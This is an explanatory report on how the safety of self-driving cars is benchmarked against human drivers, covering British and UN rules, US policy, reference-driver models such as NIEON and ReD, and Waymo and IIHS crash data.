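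Taxis also drive without passengers. If this fleet covers 30 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger, its rate rises to 390 crashes per 100 million passenger miles, slightly below the 400 for people driving themselves. Human taxi drivers cover empty miles too, so the adjustment matters most when a robotaxi replaces a private car.

This fleet would pass the average-driver benchmark even where it adds crashes, and fail the attentive-driver benchmark even where it prevents hundreds. However, a fleet that beats attentive drivers reduces crashes per mile whether it replaces a careful driver or a careless one, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter benchmark when nobody knows which kind it will replace. No benchmark based on crashes per mile can account for the added driving from new trips and empty miles. A list of forbidden failures or a test for unreasonable risk would also miss this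 if applied only to the car, because the effect depends on how people travel.

### Fewer deaths, but more pedestrians killed

Suppose that human drivers on a road network kill 100 people a year, 60 of them in vehicles and 40 on foot or on bicycles. An automated fleet then takes over all the driving. The middle column shows today's deaths divided by 1.5, Goodall's ratio, as a rough estimate of the deaths if all drivers were attentive. All the figures are invented.

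| Deaths per year | Drivers today | Attentive drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 40 | 27 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 60 |

The fleet causes fewer total deaths than either today's drivers or attentive ones, but it kills 10 more pedestrians and cyclists a year than today's drivers and 23 more than attentive ones. Using attentive drivers as the benchmark doesn't reveal this problem, because the total still combines all road users. RoSPA warns that aggregate comparisons can mask important differences, which can be avoided here by comparing each group of road users separately.

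Refusing the fleet would save 10 people outside vehicles but result in 50 more deaths inside them, which is a serious argument for accepting it if only the total matters. However, the pedestrians get none of the benefit and did not agree to the extra risk. The regulator also has other options, such as keeping the fleet on motorways until the maker finds out why it hits people on foot.

A failure-specific requirement would catch the problem if the extra deaths had a common cause that someone had listed, such as failing to see pedestrians in the dark. The result of the unreasonable-risk test would depend on whether the regulator thinks a large benefit to passengers can justify a smaller harm to others. Existing fleets do not seem to present this dilemma. Slotkin cites Waymo figures showing 93% fewer pedestrian injuries and 84% fewer cyclist crashes than with human drivers.

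### What Britain chose

Two official bodies that advise on law reform, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. They asked the public about three possible standards, which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out. A self-driving car could be

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
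- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident; or
- safer overall than the average human driver.

The standard based on fault accidents looks the strictest, since it seems to allow a car to be in a crash only when somebody else is to blame. Everyone who replied agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. In their January 2022 report, the Commissions left the choice to ministers and recommended that the law require the government to publish a standard.

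In August 2022 the UK government proposed holding self-driving cars to the standard of a competent and careful driver, which it described as safer than the average driver. Of those who responded, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions. The government's *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation* records that ministers kept the standard and wrote it into the Automated Vehicles Bill.

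The Bill became the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without them. The second aim is close to the average-driver position but better framed, because it compares the result with what would otherwise have happened. On a strict reading, it takes into account which drivers a robotaxi replaces, and even trips that would not otherwise have been made.

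The Department for Transport's draft of the principles, published in June 2026, says that "average drivers" include people who can drive well but are not always careful, as well as those who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. A careful and competent driver is therefore a higher standard than the average driver, and the Department expects vehicles that meet it to make roads safer.

The Act would have allowed an even higher standard, and several respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted one. The Department declined for three reasons. Nobody had defined what "higher than careful and competent" would look like, and most of the behaviours people suggested for it were also on the list for careful and competent driving. A higher standard would depart from the UN rules. It would also delay the cars and their safety benefits. Here the argument about the harm of delay supports the attentive-driver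 standard instead of the average-driver one.

Under the last of the ten draft principles, a company that compares its cars with human drivers should use data that come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. The company could not simply compare its crashes per mile with national statistics, because those include drivers using their phones.

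Under another draft principle, which deals with shifting harm onto pedestrians, self-driving vehicles should improve safety for everyone and avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. The Department's commentary is stricter: no improvement should come at the expense of any group's safety. The fleet in the second table clearly fails the commentary's standard, but its maker could argue that it meets the draft principle because 10 more deaths outside vehicles are not disproportionate to 50 fewer inside them.

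### Judging behaviour instead of counting crashes

The Department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road, police data are unreliable in some areas, and British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results.

According to RoSPA, human drivers have about one serious or fatal collision every one to two million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive roughly three times that distance, or 3 to 6 million miles, without any such collision before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower than that of human drivers. A trial of 20 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take three to six years to cover that distance.

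The draft principles therefore describe behaviour, covering control of the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The Department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. The Netherlands vehicle authority is considering a similar method for lane-keeping systems. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

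This approach works better for machines than for people. A learner who drives attentively in front of an examiner may text at the wheel a week later, so a driving test measures skill much better than care. An automated car should behave the same way after the test unless its software changes. But a test drive of a few hours, or even a few thousand simulated situations, will probably miss a fault that appears once in a million miles. A car can pass a test of its behaviour and still crash more often than an attentive driver, so the annual fleet monitoring required by the Act matters as much as the initial approval.

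The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and the government had not announced its decision by early December. Lightwood (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final principles would go before it for approval in 2027, so the wording could still change. ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

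### What the public thinks

The Department for Transport also commissioned research for the consultation. In six deliberative workshops across three places, participants learned about the subject and discussed it before giving a view. *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) reports that they gave moderate support to the careful and competent driver as a benchmark. Support was stronger when people understood that this driver is better than the average one.

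Many participants found the phrase ambiguous and thought it needed explaining. They described good driving as behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a sensible speed, and seldom in terms of statistics. One suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. Six workshops cannot show how common these views are in the population, but they suggest that people find a careful driver easier to picture than a crash rate.

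A survey by DG Cities, which the Department also cites, found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that raising the standard above the careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support. This complicates the argument that delaying automated cars leads to avoidable deaths. If a stricter benchmark makes people more willing to use the cars, faster adoption could offset some of those deaths, though nobody has measured how many.

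DG Cities also found that messages about the cars' safety features worked better than messages about human error. Slotkin's comparison with 115 deaths a day is a message about human error, so it may do little to persuade people to ride in the cars, even if it is a sound reason to allow them.

### The UN rules

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the two treaties under which the United Nations sets vehicle standards. Regulations under a 1958 agreement bind the countries that apply them, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and those countries accept each other's approvals. Global technical regulations under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, are templates that each country can choose to adopt.

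In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two rules for automated driving, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules. Both cover SAE Level 3 and above and require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also require the absence of unreasonable risk, which the template treats as the general safety standard. The template also says that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which is closer to a rule about a specific failure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that no driving system could always meet this requirement, because sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably and cars take time to stop.

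The binding version, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will be adopted and take effect around 30 January 2027. A country that accepts it can still postpone applying it. The template needed no such waiting period, but it doesn't apply to cars in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

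Neither text specifies how a company should prove that its car matches a competent and careful driver, and the accompanying guidance was still a draft at the time of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed wording that treats the driver as a general concept and has each manufacturer explain how it applied that concept. The manufacturer may use a reference driver, show that the car behaves as a careful driver would, or combine the two methods. The wording does not presume that either method is better. Britain proposed the distinction between them in May 2026, according to a separate GlobalAutoRegs entry.

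The two kinds of proof can lead to different verdicts on the same car. Suppose a car follows the one ahead at a gap of 1 second and brakes within half a second when that car brakes. In a simulated emergency, it would do better than a reference driver who started from the same gap and took a full second to react. But an assessor looking at behaviour would fail it for tailgating. The UN's older rule for lane-keeping systems already contains reference drivers with fixed reaction times.

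When countries recognise each other's approvals, the freedom to choose a method means that a car that passed a lenient assessment in one country could go on sale in others. In January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Swiss delegate asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. The standard a car must meet therefore depends largely on how strictly the granting authority reads "competent and careful".

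The draft guidance offers some protection against using the average driver under another name, because it calls for appropriate selection and processing of any data about the driving population. A sensible reading is that drivers who were texting or drunk should be removed from the data. The British draft says this explicitly, but the summary does not.

### The United States

The United States supported the new rules in June 2026, but the vote did not create a federal standard. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that once the forum endorses a template, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of it. A country that decides it cannot do so must give the forum its reason in writing. According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force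 in May 2026.

The "competent and careful driver" standard is hard to adopt under American law. A British official can judge whether a car drives carefully, but American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves a model before sale. Federal standards must therefore be objective, with tests definite enough for a company to tell whether it complies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation relies on this point, although it supported the template internationally.

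The federal government seems to be moving towards tests of driving behaviour. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, in response to mishaps. NHTSA has also planned a rule based on particular driving skills that it could test repeatedly. Depending on the skills it chose, NHTSA could use such a rule to identify a car that brakes as late as a texting driver, without comparing crash rates.

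In January 2026, a House committee instead discussed a draft bill that would have required companies to write a safety case and let them certify it themselves, according to Smart Cities Dive. In February, a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set safety standards and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* describes another bill, which would create a performance standard for heavy and other commercial vehicles but leave out most robotaxis.

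The United States has no federal benchmark, so American companies choose their own comparison when they publish safety results, usually the average driver. Britain's Department for Transport notes that one operator also uses an ideal driver, who under some definitions may be similar to the careful and competent driver in British law.

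## How do engineers model an attentive driver?

A rule that a car must match an attentive driver is useful only if someone can work out what that driver would have done in a particular emergency. Engineers do this with the kind of computer model described earlier, called a reference model. The draft guidance to UN Regulation No. 185 allows such models, and Waymo cited one after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica. The models differ mostly in when the driver starts to brake. At 30 mph, a car travels nearly 7 metres farther if the driver brakes half a second later.

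### Replaying a near-crash with a different driver

The usual method is counterfactual simulation, which replays a real event with one thing changed. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, applied it to near-crashes from SHRP 2 in which another car had cut in front of the recorded driver. For each event, they marked the other car's position in the video and used the marks to reconstruct how both cars had moved. They then found when the recorded driver began to slow down, defined as a deceleration of 0.2 m/s², and replaced everything the driver did from then on with travel at a constant speed. They let a driver model take over from the point where the model would start braking, and compared the result with what the real driver had done.

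They also ran every event with nobody braking. Of the 38 near-crashes, 24 became crashes and 14 still ended without contact, so only the 24 can show whether a model avoids crashes.

The method has a built-in weakness because the other car follows its recorded path whatever the model does, whereas a real driver might have braked or swerved back on seeing the danger.

### A driver with a fixed delay

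UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways. One of its annexes describes two models of a "competent and careful" driver, to help decide which crashes such a driver could prevent. The models cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. If the model would have avoided the crash, the automated system should avoid it too. Both models can brake but not steer.

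The regulation's first model, here called the fixed-delay model, waits a fixed time before braking. It appears in a safety framework from Japan's carmakers' association. Olleja and colleagues describe how it handles a cut-in. The modelled driver does not respond while a car in the next lane stays within a "wandering zone" of 0.375 metres to either side of its lane's centre. Once the car leaves this zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to reach the brake. The driver then brakes if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, reaching a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

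Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) and a car ahead in the next lane is travelling at 15, so the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. The slower car starts to change lanes, moving sideways at 1 metre per second. It leaves the wandering zone after 0.375 seconds, so the model can start braking 1.15 seconds later, about 1.5 seconds after the lane change began.

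To avoid a crash, the modelled driver must eliminate the closing speed of 10 metres per second before the gap runs out. While the brakes build up to full force, the gap shrinks by about 5.5 metres and the closing speed falls to 7.7 metres per second. At full force, the gap shrinks by another 3.9 metres (7.7² ÷ (2 × 7.6)) before the closing speed reaches zero. The driver needs about 9.5 metres in total.

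| Gap when the lane change starts | Model starts to brake | Gap at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.0 s | 20.0 m | Avoided with 10.5 m to spare |
| 30 m | 1.5 s | 14.8 m | Avoided with 5.3 m to spare |
| 20 m | 1.5 s | 4.8 m | Crash |

In the top row, the model is ready to brake at 1.5 seconds but waits another half-second for the time to collision to fall to 2 seconds. In the bottom row, the model crashes, so the regulation's guidance would class the crash as unpreventable, and a system that also crashed would not be at fault. But a driver who braked half a second earlier than the model would have avoided the crash by about 30 centimetres.

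The delay is the same however fast the other car moves across, so a faster cut-in leaves the model less time to spare. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and both cars are 1.8 metres wide and centred, the other car must move 1.7 metres sideways before it is in the way. At half a metre per second, that takes 3.4 seconds, and the model can brake 1.5 seconds before the cars overlap. At 1.5 metres per second, the model brakes about a quarter of a second after they start to overlap.

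### A driver who brakes by degrees

The regulation's other model, the fuzzy safety model, has no fixed delay. It projects the paths of both cars and checks whether the other car is heading into the lane and would leave too small a gap. If so, it calculates two scores between 0 and 1, one for how far the situation has departed from careful, defensive driving and the other for how close a crash is. The model is called "fuzzy" because it uses these graded scores instead of a yes-or-no threshold.

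The two scores determine how hard the fuzzy model brakes. While the crash score is 0, braking rises in proportion to the other score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². Once the crash score is above 0, braking can reach 6 m/s². This is still gentler than the fixed-delay model's 7.6 m/s², so the fuzzy model relies on braking early.

### Do the UN models brake like careful people?

Olleja and colleagues ran both models on the 38 near-crashes. SHRP 2's reviewers had marked none of the drivers as distracted, and all of the drivers avoided crashing.

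| | Real drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Typical start of braking, compared with the real driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

All three crashes involved a car that moved across quickly, as expected from the arithmetic above. None of the four events in which the fixed-delay model never braked ended in a crash. The fuzzy model braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. In its developers' earlier test on ordinary motorway traffic, it had also braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

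The regulation uses the fixed-delay model to represent a careful, undistracted driver, but the model brakes half a second later than real undistracted drivers do. In the SHRP 2 data that Higgins and colleagues analysed, drivers took roughly that much longer to react when handling a phone. Those were different events, so the match may be a coincidence.

The sample could make the models look better or worse than they are. It left out drivers who swerved instead of braking and events that ended in a crash, although crashes made up fewer than 0.5% of the 685 events in the original search. On the other hand, SHRP 2 found most of its near-crashes by looking for harsh braking or swerving, so it would have missed drivers who saw the cut-in coming and eased off. Two-thirds of the drivers in the 38 events were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think that, on balance, the drivers were average or worse.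 If so, a careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, which strengthens the case against the fixed-delay model and somewhat weakens the case against the fuzzy one.

A model that brakes too late sets a standard that allows crashes an attentive person would have avoided, while one that brakes too early can set a standard that no person could meet. Suppose that a car in the next lane wobbles slightly, then swerves across two seconds later. The fuzzy model might slow down at the wobble and avoid a crash, but even a careful person would have ignored the wobble and been unable to avoid it. A manufacturer that tuned its car to match such a model would also face the needless braking described earlier.

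Three crashes in 24 are too few to say how often the fixed-delay model fails, and the study covered only cut-ins. The results still show that regulators adopted a numerical definition of a careful driver without checking it against people in real emergencies. Olleja and colleagues found only one earlier assessment of the models, the one on ordinary motorway traffic.

### Starting the clock at the moment of surprise

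Any model that includes a reaction time must specify when to start timing. If the car ahead brakes for a red light that everyone can see, its brake lights give the driver behind no new information, so a driver who brakes three seconds later is not slow. On an empty motorway, the driver should respond to the same brake lights immediately.

Waymo's model of an unimpaired driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It times the driver's response from the moment of surprise, meaning the first visible sign that contradicts what a driver would expect. For example, a driver expects a car at a side road to give way, and the surprise comes when that car is still moving too fast to stop comfortably.

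The delay then depends on how quickly the evidence builds up. Waymo's researchers fitted this relationship to 36 rear-end events from SHRP 2, nearly all near-crashes, in which the driver was unimpaired and watching the road. Two people went through the video of each event and marked when the surprise began and when it was clear that the gap was closing. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and the best fit was

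response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the car ahead brakes so hard that the danger is obvious at once, the modeled driver responds in 0.63 seconds. If the evidence takes 2 seconds to build up, the response takes 1.57 seconds. A fixed reaction time of 1.25 seconds, which an influential review had proposed for brake lights, would be too slow in the first case and too fast in the second. But the build-up time explained only about 30% of the variation between drivers, so the formula describes a typical attentive driver and captures little of how widely attentive drivers differ. Waymo has since fitted similar formulas to other kinds of conflict.

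NIEON then brakes harder than either UN model, reaching 8.3 m/s² in under 0.3 seconds. In the cut-in example, it would need about 7.4 metres to get rid of the closing speed, compared with 9.5 metres for the fixed-delay model. It can also swerve. The simulation runs each event three times, with NIEON only braking, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and counts only the best result. This favours NIEON over a real driver, who, as Kusano and colleagues acknowledge, has to commit to one of these without knowing how it will turn out.

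Waymo makes the comparison stricter or looser by changing the constant in the formula. For example, reducing it from 0.63 to 0.43 would make the model respond 0.2 seconds earlier in every event, a difference of about 2.7 metres at 30 mph. According to Kusano and colleagues, this is roughly like choosing a quicker percentile of the human population. Waymo sets a stricter value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles, because the injuries are likely to be worse, and says it tightens both over time. In 2022, Waymo reported that its system was consistently as good as NIEON or better at avoiding both collisions overall and those that could cause serious injury.

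### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

The most detailed published comparison uses real fatal crashes from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo runs its taxis. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), an SAE International paper, reports the results. Waymo released the study with the same figures in 2022, so the paper is not evidence about the company's current software.

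An outside engineering firm, which did not know who would use its work, reconstructed 91 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 using police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, vehicle data recorders. Scanlon and colleagues kept 72 of them, excluding crashes that involved heavy vehicles, happened on roads with limits above 45 mph or happened in places that Waymo's maps did not cover. They then replaced each eligible driver in turn with a simulated Waymo car, 91 drivers in all.

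In 52 of these cases, the original driver made the mistake that led to the crash, for example by running a red light. The simulated car did not make the same mistake, so no crash followed. In the other 39, the original driver had to respond to somebody else's mistake. In three of those, the simulated car was hit from behind and could not have prevented it. It avoided 20 crashes by preventing an emergency from developing, for example by slowing early for a car edging into a junction. In the remaining 16, it had to brake or swerve hard, and only these cases test the car against NIEON.

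| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided at junctions (of 9) | 5 | 3 |
| Crashes avoided with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles (of 7) | 7 | 7 |
| All crashes avoided (of 16) | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury, compared with the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system avoided two more crashes than NIEON, which is too small a difference to establish that it was better at avoiding them. The evidence on severity is a little stronger. In all six events where NIEON crashed, Waymo's system either avoided the crash or had a lower risk of serious injury, mainly because it responded earlier. All six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, and in three NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve when the vehicles hit.

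Scanlon and colleagues also made some choices that worked against Waymo's system. For example, they assumed that every part of its software was running unusually slowly at once, which would rarely happen on the road.

### What NIEON borrows from the car it is judging

The simulation puts NIEON in control of the automated car only at the moment of conflict, at whatever speed and position the car had reached. The benchmark therefore measures collision avoidance, which is braking or steering well in an emergency, but not conflict avoidance, which is driving so that the emergency does not arise.

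One of the Chandler crashes shows the effect. The original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. Waymo's car was at the limit, so NIEON was too, and it could not brake enough to hit the other vehicle more slowly than the original driver had. The simulated attentive driver therefore had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the original driver.

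For the same reason, the tailgating car in the earlier example could pass a comparison with NIEON, which would take over at the same short gap. This matters for distraction because a short gap also makes a brief glance away dangerous.

Kusano and colleagues cite the 84% figure as support for using NIEON as a benchmark of high-quality driving, but it doesn't show how many serious injuries attentive people would have prevented in Chandler. NIEON achieved it from the positions and speeds that Waymo's car had chosen, and only in the 16 events left after Waymo's car had avoided 20 others. An attentive person might have arrived faster or slower, and might have got into some of those 20 emergencies. To get closer to an answer, Scanlon and colleagues suggest putting NIEON in the original driver's place and letting it take over from there.

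The other method is to model the careful driving that comes before an emergency. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does this with formulas for the distances a car should keep from others so that it does not cause a crash or get into a situation where it can't avoid one. It sets limits on how a car should drive but does not predict what an attentive person would do.

### ReD: a model that can change its mind

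In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor to NIEON called ReD, short for "Reference Driver", which it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON predicts when a driver would respond, then tries three fixed manoeuvres. ReD also chooses the manoeuvre and can revise it as the situation develops. It doesn't need a person to mark the moment of surprise in each event, so Waymo can run it on thousands of scenarios.

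ReD is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, these preferences include keeping up speed, staying in lane and not crashing. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) turn this theory into a calculation that repeats many times during each simulated drive.

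The model starts with an estimate, called a belief, of where the other vehicle is and how fast it is moving. It updates this estimate from the vehicle's apparent size and its looming, which is how fast that size changes. Like a person, it does not detect very slow looming, so it can miss a small difference in speed when the other vehicle is far away. It then uses the estimate to generate many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. If the vehicle starts to break the rules, the model gives the lawful paths less weight.

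Next, the model compares those paths with its current plan. The worse the plan looks, the more surprise builds up, and when the total reaches a threshold, the model looks for a new plan. It tries a limited number of combinations of braking and steering and scores each one on expected free energy. The score is worse for likely collisions, harsh braking or steering, leaving the lane, losing speed and small safety margins. The model picks the plan with the best score and keeps checking it in the same way. It includes 0.2 seconds as a rough allowance for moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake.

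In one simulated run, the model followed another car at 15 metres per second (34 mph) with a gap of 1.5 seconds. The car ahead braked hard. The model took 0.6 seconds to register the braking, 0.6 seconds to build up enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. The delay resulted from how fast the danger became clear, whereas in the fixed-delay model it is an input.

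### How well does ReD match people?

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three situations. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two, then tested it on the third without changing anything.

| Situation | Human data | How the model compared |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | Pooled results of earlier experiments on braking | Response times rose with the following gap, as people's do; it crashed only at a gap of 0.5 s |
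| An oncoming car crosses into the lane | 21 or 22 drives in each of three versions, in a simulator in Leeds | Similar choices and crashes, but it often steered later than people did |
| A car turns right at a red light into the driver's path | 26 drives in each of two versions, in a simulator in Guelph, Canada | Typical response times within about 0.2 s of people's; slightly fewer crashes in the harder version |

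The Leeds data come from *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), a study of which way people swerve as well as how quickly. When the oncoming car cut sharply across the road, most people escaped by steering behind it. When it drifted only partly into their lane, they steered towards the edge of the road. In the intermediate version, it headed straight at them, and most crashed. They could not tell whether it would keep coming or turn back, so neither side looked safe.

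People in this experiment typically responded 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the oncoming car began to move across. In a braking test, a response that slow would look like that of someone reading a message. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), another paper for SAE International, describes the pattern as stimulus, wait, response. It attributes the wait to uncertainty, the time left and the escape routes available, and criticises general reaction times for not accounting for these factors. A rule that treated any response slower than 1.5 seconds as a sign of inattention would therefore be wrong for head-on conflicts.

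ReD reproduced the crashes in the in-between version, hitting the oncoming car in 82% of runs. That fell to 52% when Schumann and colleagues let it evaluate ten times as many plans. When they removed the gradual build-up of surprise, it responded much faster than people in all three situations and no longer crashed in the one at the red light. These tests support the idea that limited planning and hesitation contribute to human crashes, and that the model needs both to reproduce human behavior.

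The red-light test is the most convincing because nobody had adjusted the model to fit it, but it covers only one situation and 52 people. About a tenth of the people in its harder version hit the turning car without visibly reacting. Schumann and colleagues suggest that these people may have been distracted, and the model does not represent distraction.

The model also assumes that the other driver never reacts to it, and it has been tested with only one other vehicle at a time. In an earlier version of the paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) call hand-tuning impractical on a large scale.

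Waymo says that ReD can also model how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict, which would address NIEON's main weakness. The published comparison does not test this, because in all three situations another vehicle creates the danger and the model has to respond.

A more realistic model may also set a lower standard. In the in-between version of the head-on conflict, an automated car that crashed four times out of five would match ReD. NIEON would probably be harder to match, because it counts whichever manoeuvre worked best. Realism is appropriate for establishing what a careful person could have done, which is the test in the UN rules, but not for anyone who, like RoSPA, thinks an automated car should do better than that.

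### Who builds the benchmark

NIEON and ReD both come from Waymo, which uses them to judge its own cars. Waymo chose the data, the response times and the scenarios, and it runs the simulations. Four of the seven people who wrote the main paper on ReD work there, and Waymo staff helped run the study that supplied the Leeds data. The company has an interest in a model that its cars can beat, but it also has reasons to set a demanding one, since it uses the results to find faults before its cars reach the road.

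The problem extends beyond Waymo. The carmakers' association produced the fixed-delay model, and Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation contains no justification for its numbers. In the worked cut-in example, a half-second change made an unpreventable crash preventable. An outsider could check such a choice by running the model on crashes that the company did not select, as Olleja and colleagues in effect did for the UN models. Volvo Cars supported part of that work, but the results reflected poorly on a benchmark that carmakers have to meet.

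A model that learns from recordings of human driving might depend less on numbers that engineers choose. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes one because existing rule-based models handle only one to three other road users and are of little use for judging whether a car drives smoothly. Such a model would also learn from drivers on their phones, unless someone removed them from the recordings first. Schumann and colleagues point out that emergencies are rare in such recordings, so the model would have the least data on the situations where the benchmark matters.

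Waymo has released the research code for ReD under a licence that allows non-commercial use, including academic benchmarking. University researchers can therefore test whether the model behaves like an attentive driver in crashes they choose. To check Waymo's conclusions about its own cars, they would also need the scenarios and the cars' simulated behaviour.

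## Do driverless cars avoid the crashes that distracted drivers cause?

Waymo's driverless cars run into the vehicle ahead about a tenth as often per mile as human drivers, and they rarely hit fixed objects. Both are typical crashes for someone looking at a phone. Nearly all of the evidence comes from one company, and the rear-end figure is based on two crashes. But the overall gap between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers is large enough that removing phone users from the human average changes it only a little.

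### Which crashes suggest inattention

As the SHRP 2 odds ratios showed, drivers handling a phone are especially likely to hit the vehicle ahead or run off the road. Neither type of crash proves that the driver was distracted. An attentive driver who follows too closely can hit the car ahead, and a driver who runs off the road may be asleep, drunk or going too fast for a bend. Distracted drivers also crash while turning at junctions, and those crashes are usually recorded as collisions between crossing vehicles.

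It also matters whether a car in a rear-end crash was the striking vehicle, meaning the one that ran into the car ahead, or the struck vehicle. A count that mixes the two is a poor measure of attention.

A driverless car that rarely hits the vehicle ahead avoids a type of crash that distraction can cause, but this could be due as much to its following distance as to its constant monitoring of the road.

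### How IIHS counted the crashes

Until June 2025, companies running automated cars had to report almost any contact to NHTSA. In their IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to pick out the crashes that would also have appeared in police records if a person had been driving.

The analysis started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Of these, 239 were excluded because they happened off public roads, had a human driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. Two more were excluded for having no usable description, leaving 736.

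The three researchers then read the company's description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They generally assumed no report if someone complained of pain but left the scene, and always assumed a report if an airbag had gone off. Two of the three had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, together 22% of the total, and counted every "maybe" as a crash, which makes the driverless cars look less safe.

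As a check, they searched the federal data for any mention of police involvement and found one for 68% of the "yes" incidents, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. The judgements therefore reflect real differences between crashes, although they probably include some crashes that nobody reported.

Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so only its crash rate could be calculated. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million, excluding motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

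This result depends heavily on how the researchers read the descriptions. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved a driverless Waymo. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases gives 0.5, 88% less. The first figure is unfair to Waymo because it compares all its incidents, even scraped bumpers, with only the human crashes that reached the police. The second is probably too favorable to Waymo.

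### What kinds of crash Waymo's cars have

Teoh and colleagues also compared crash types. The first two rows of the table cover crashes between two vehicles only.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
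| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| Hit a fixed object | 1 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 85% lower (98% lower to 9% higher) |
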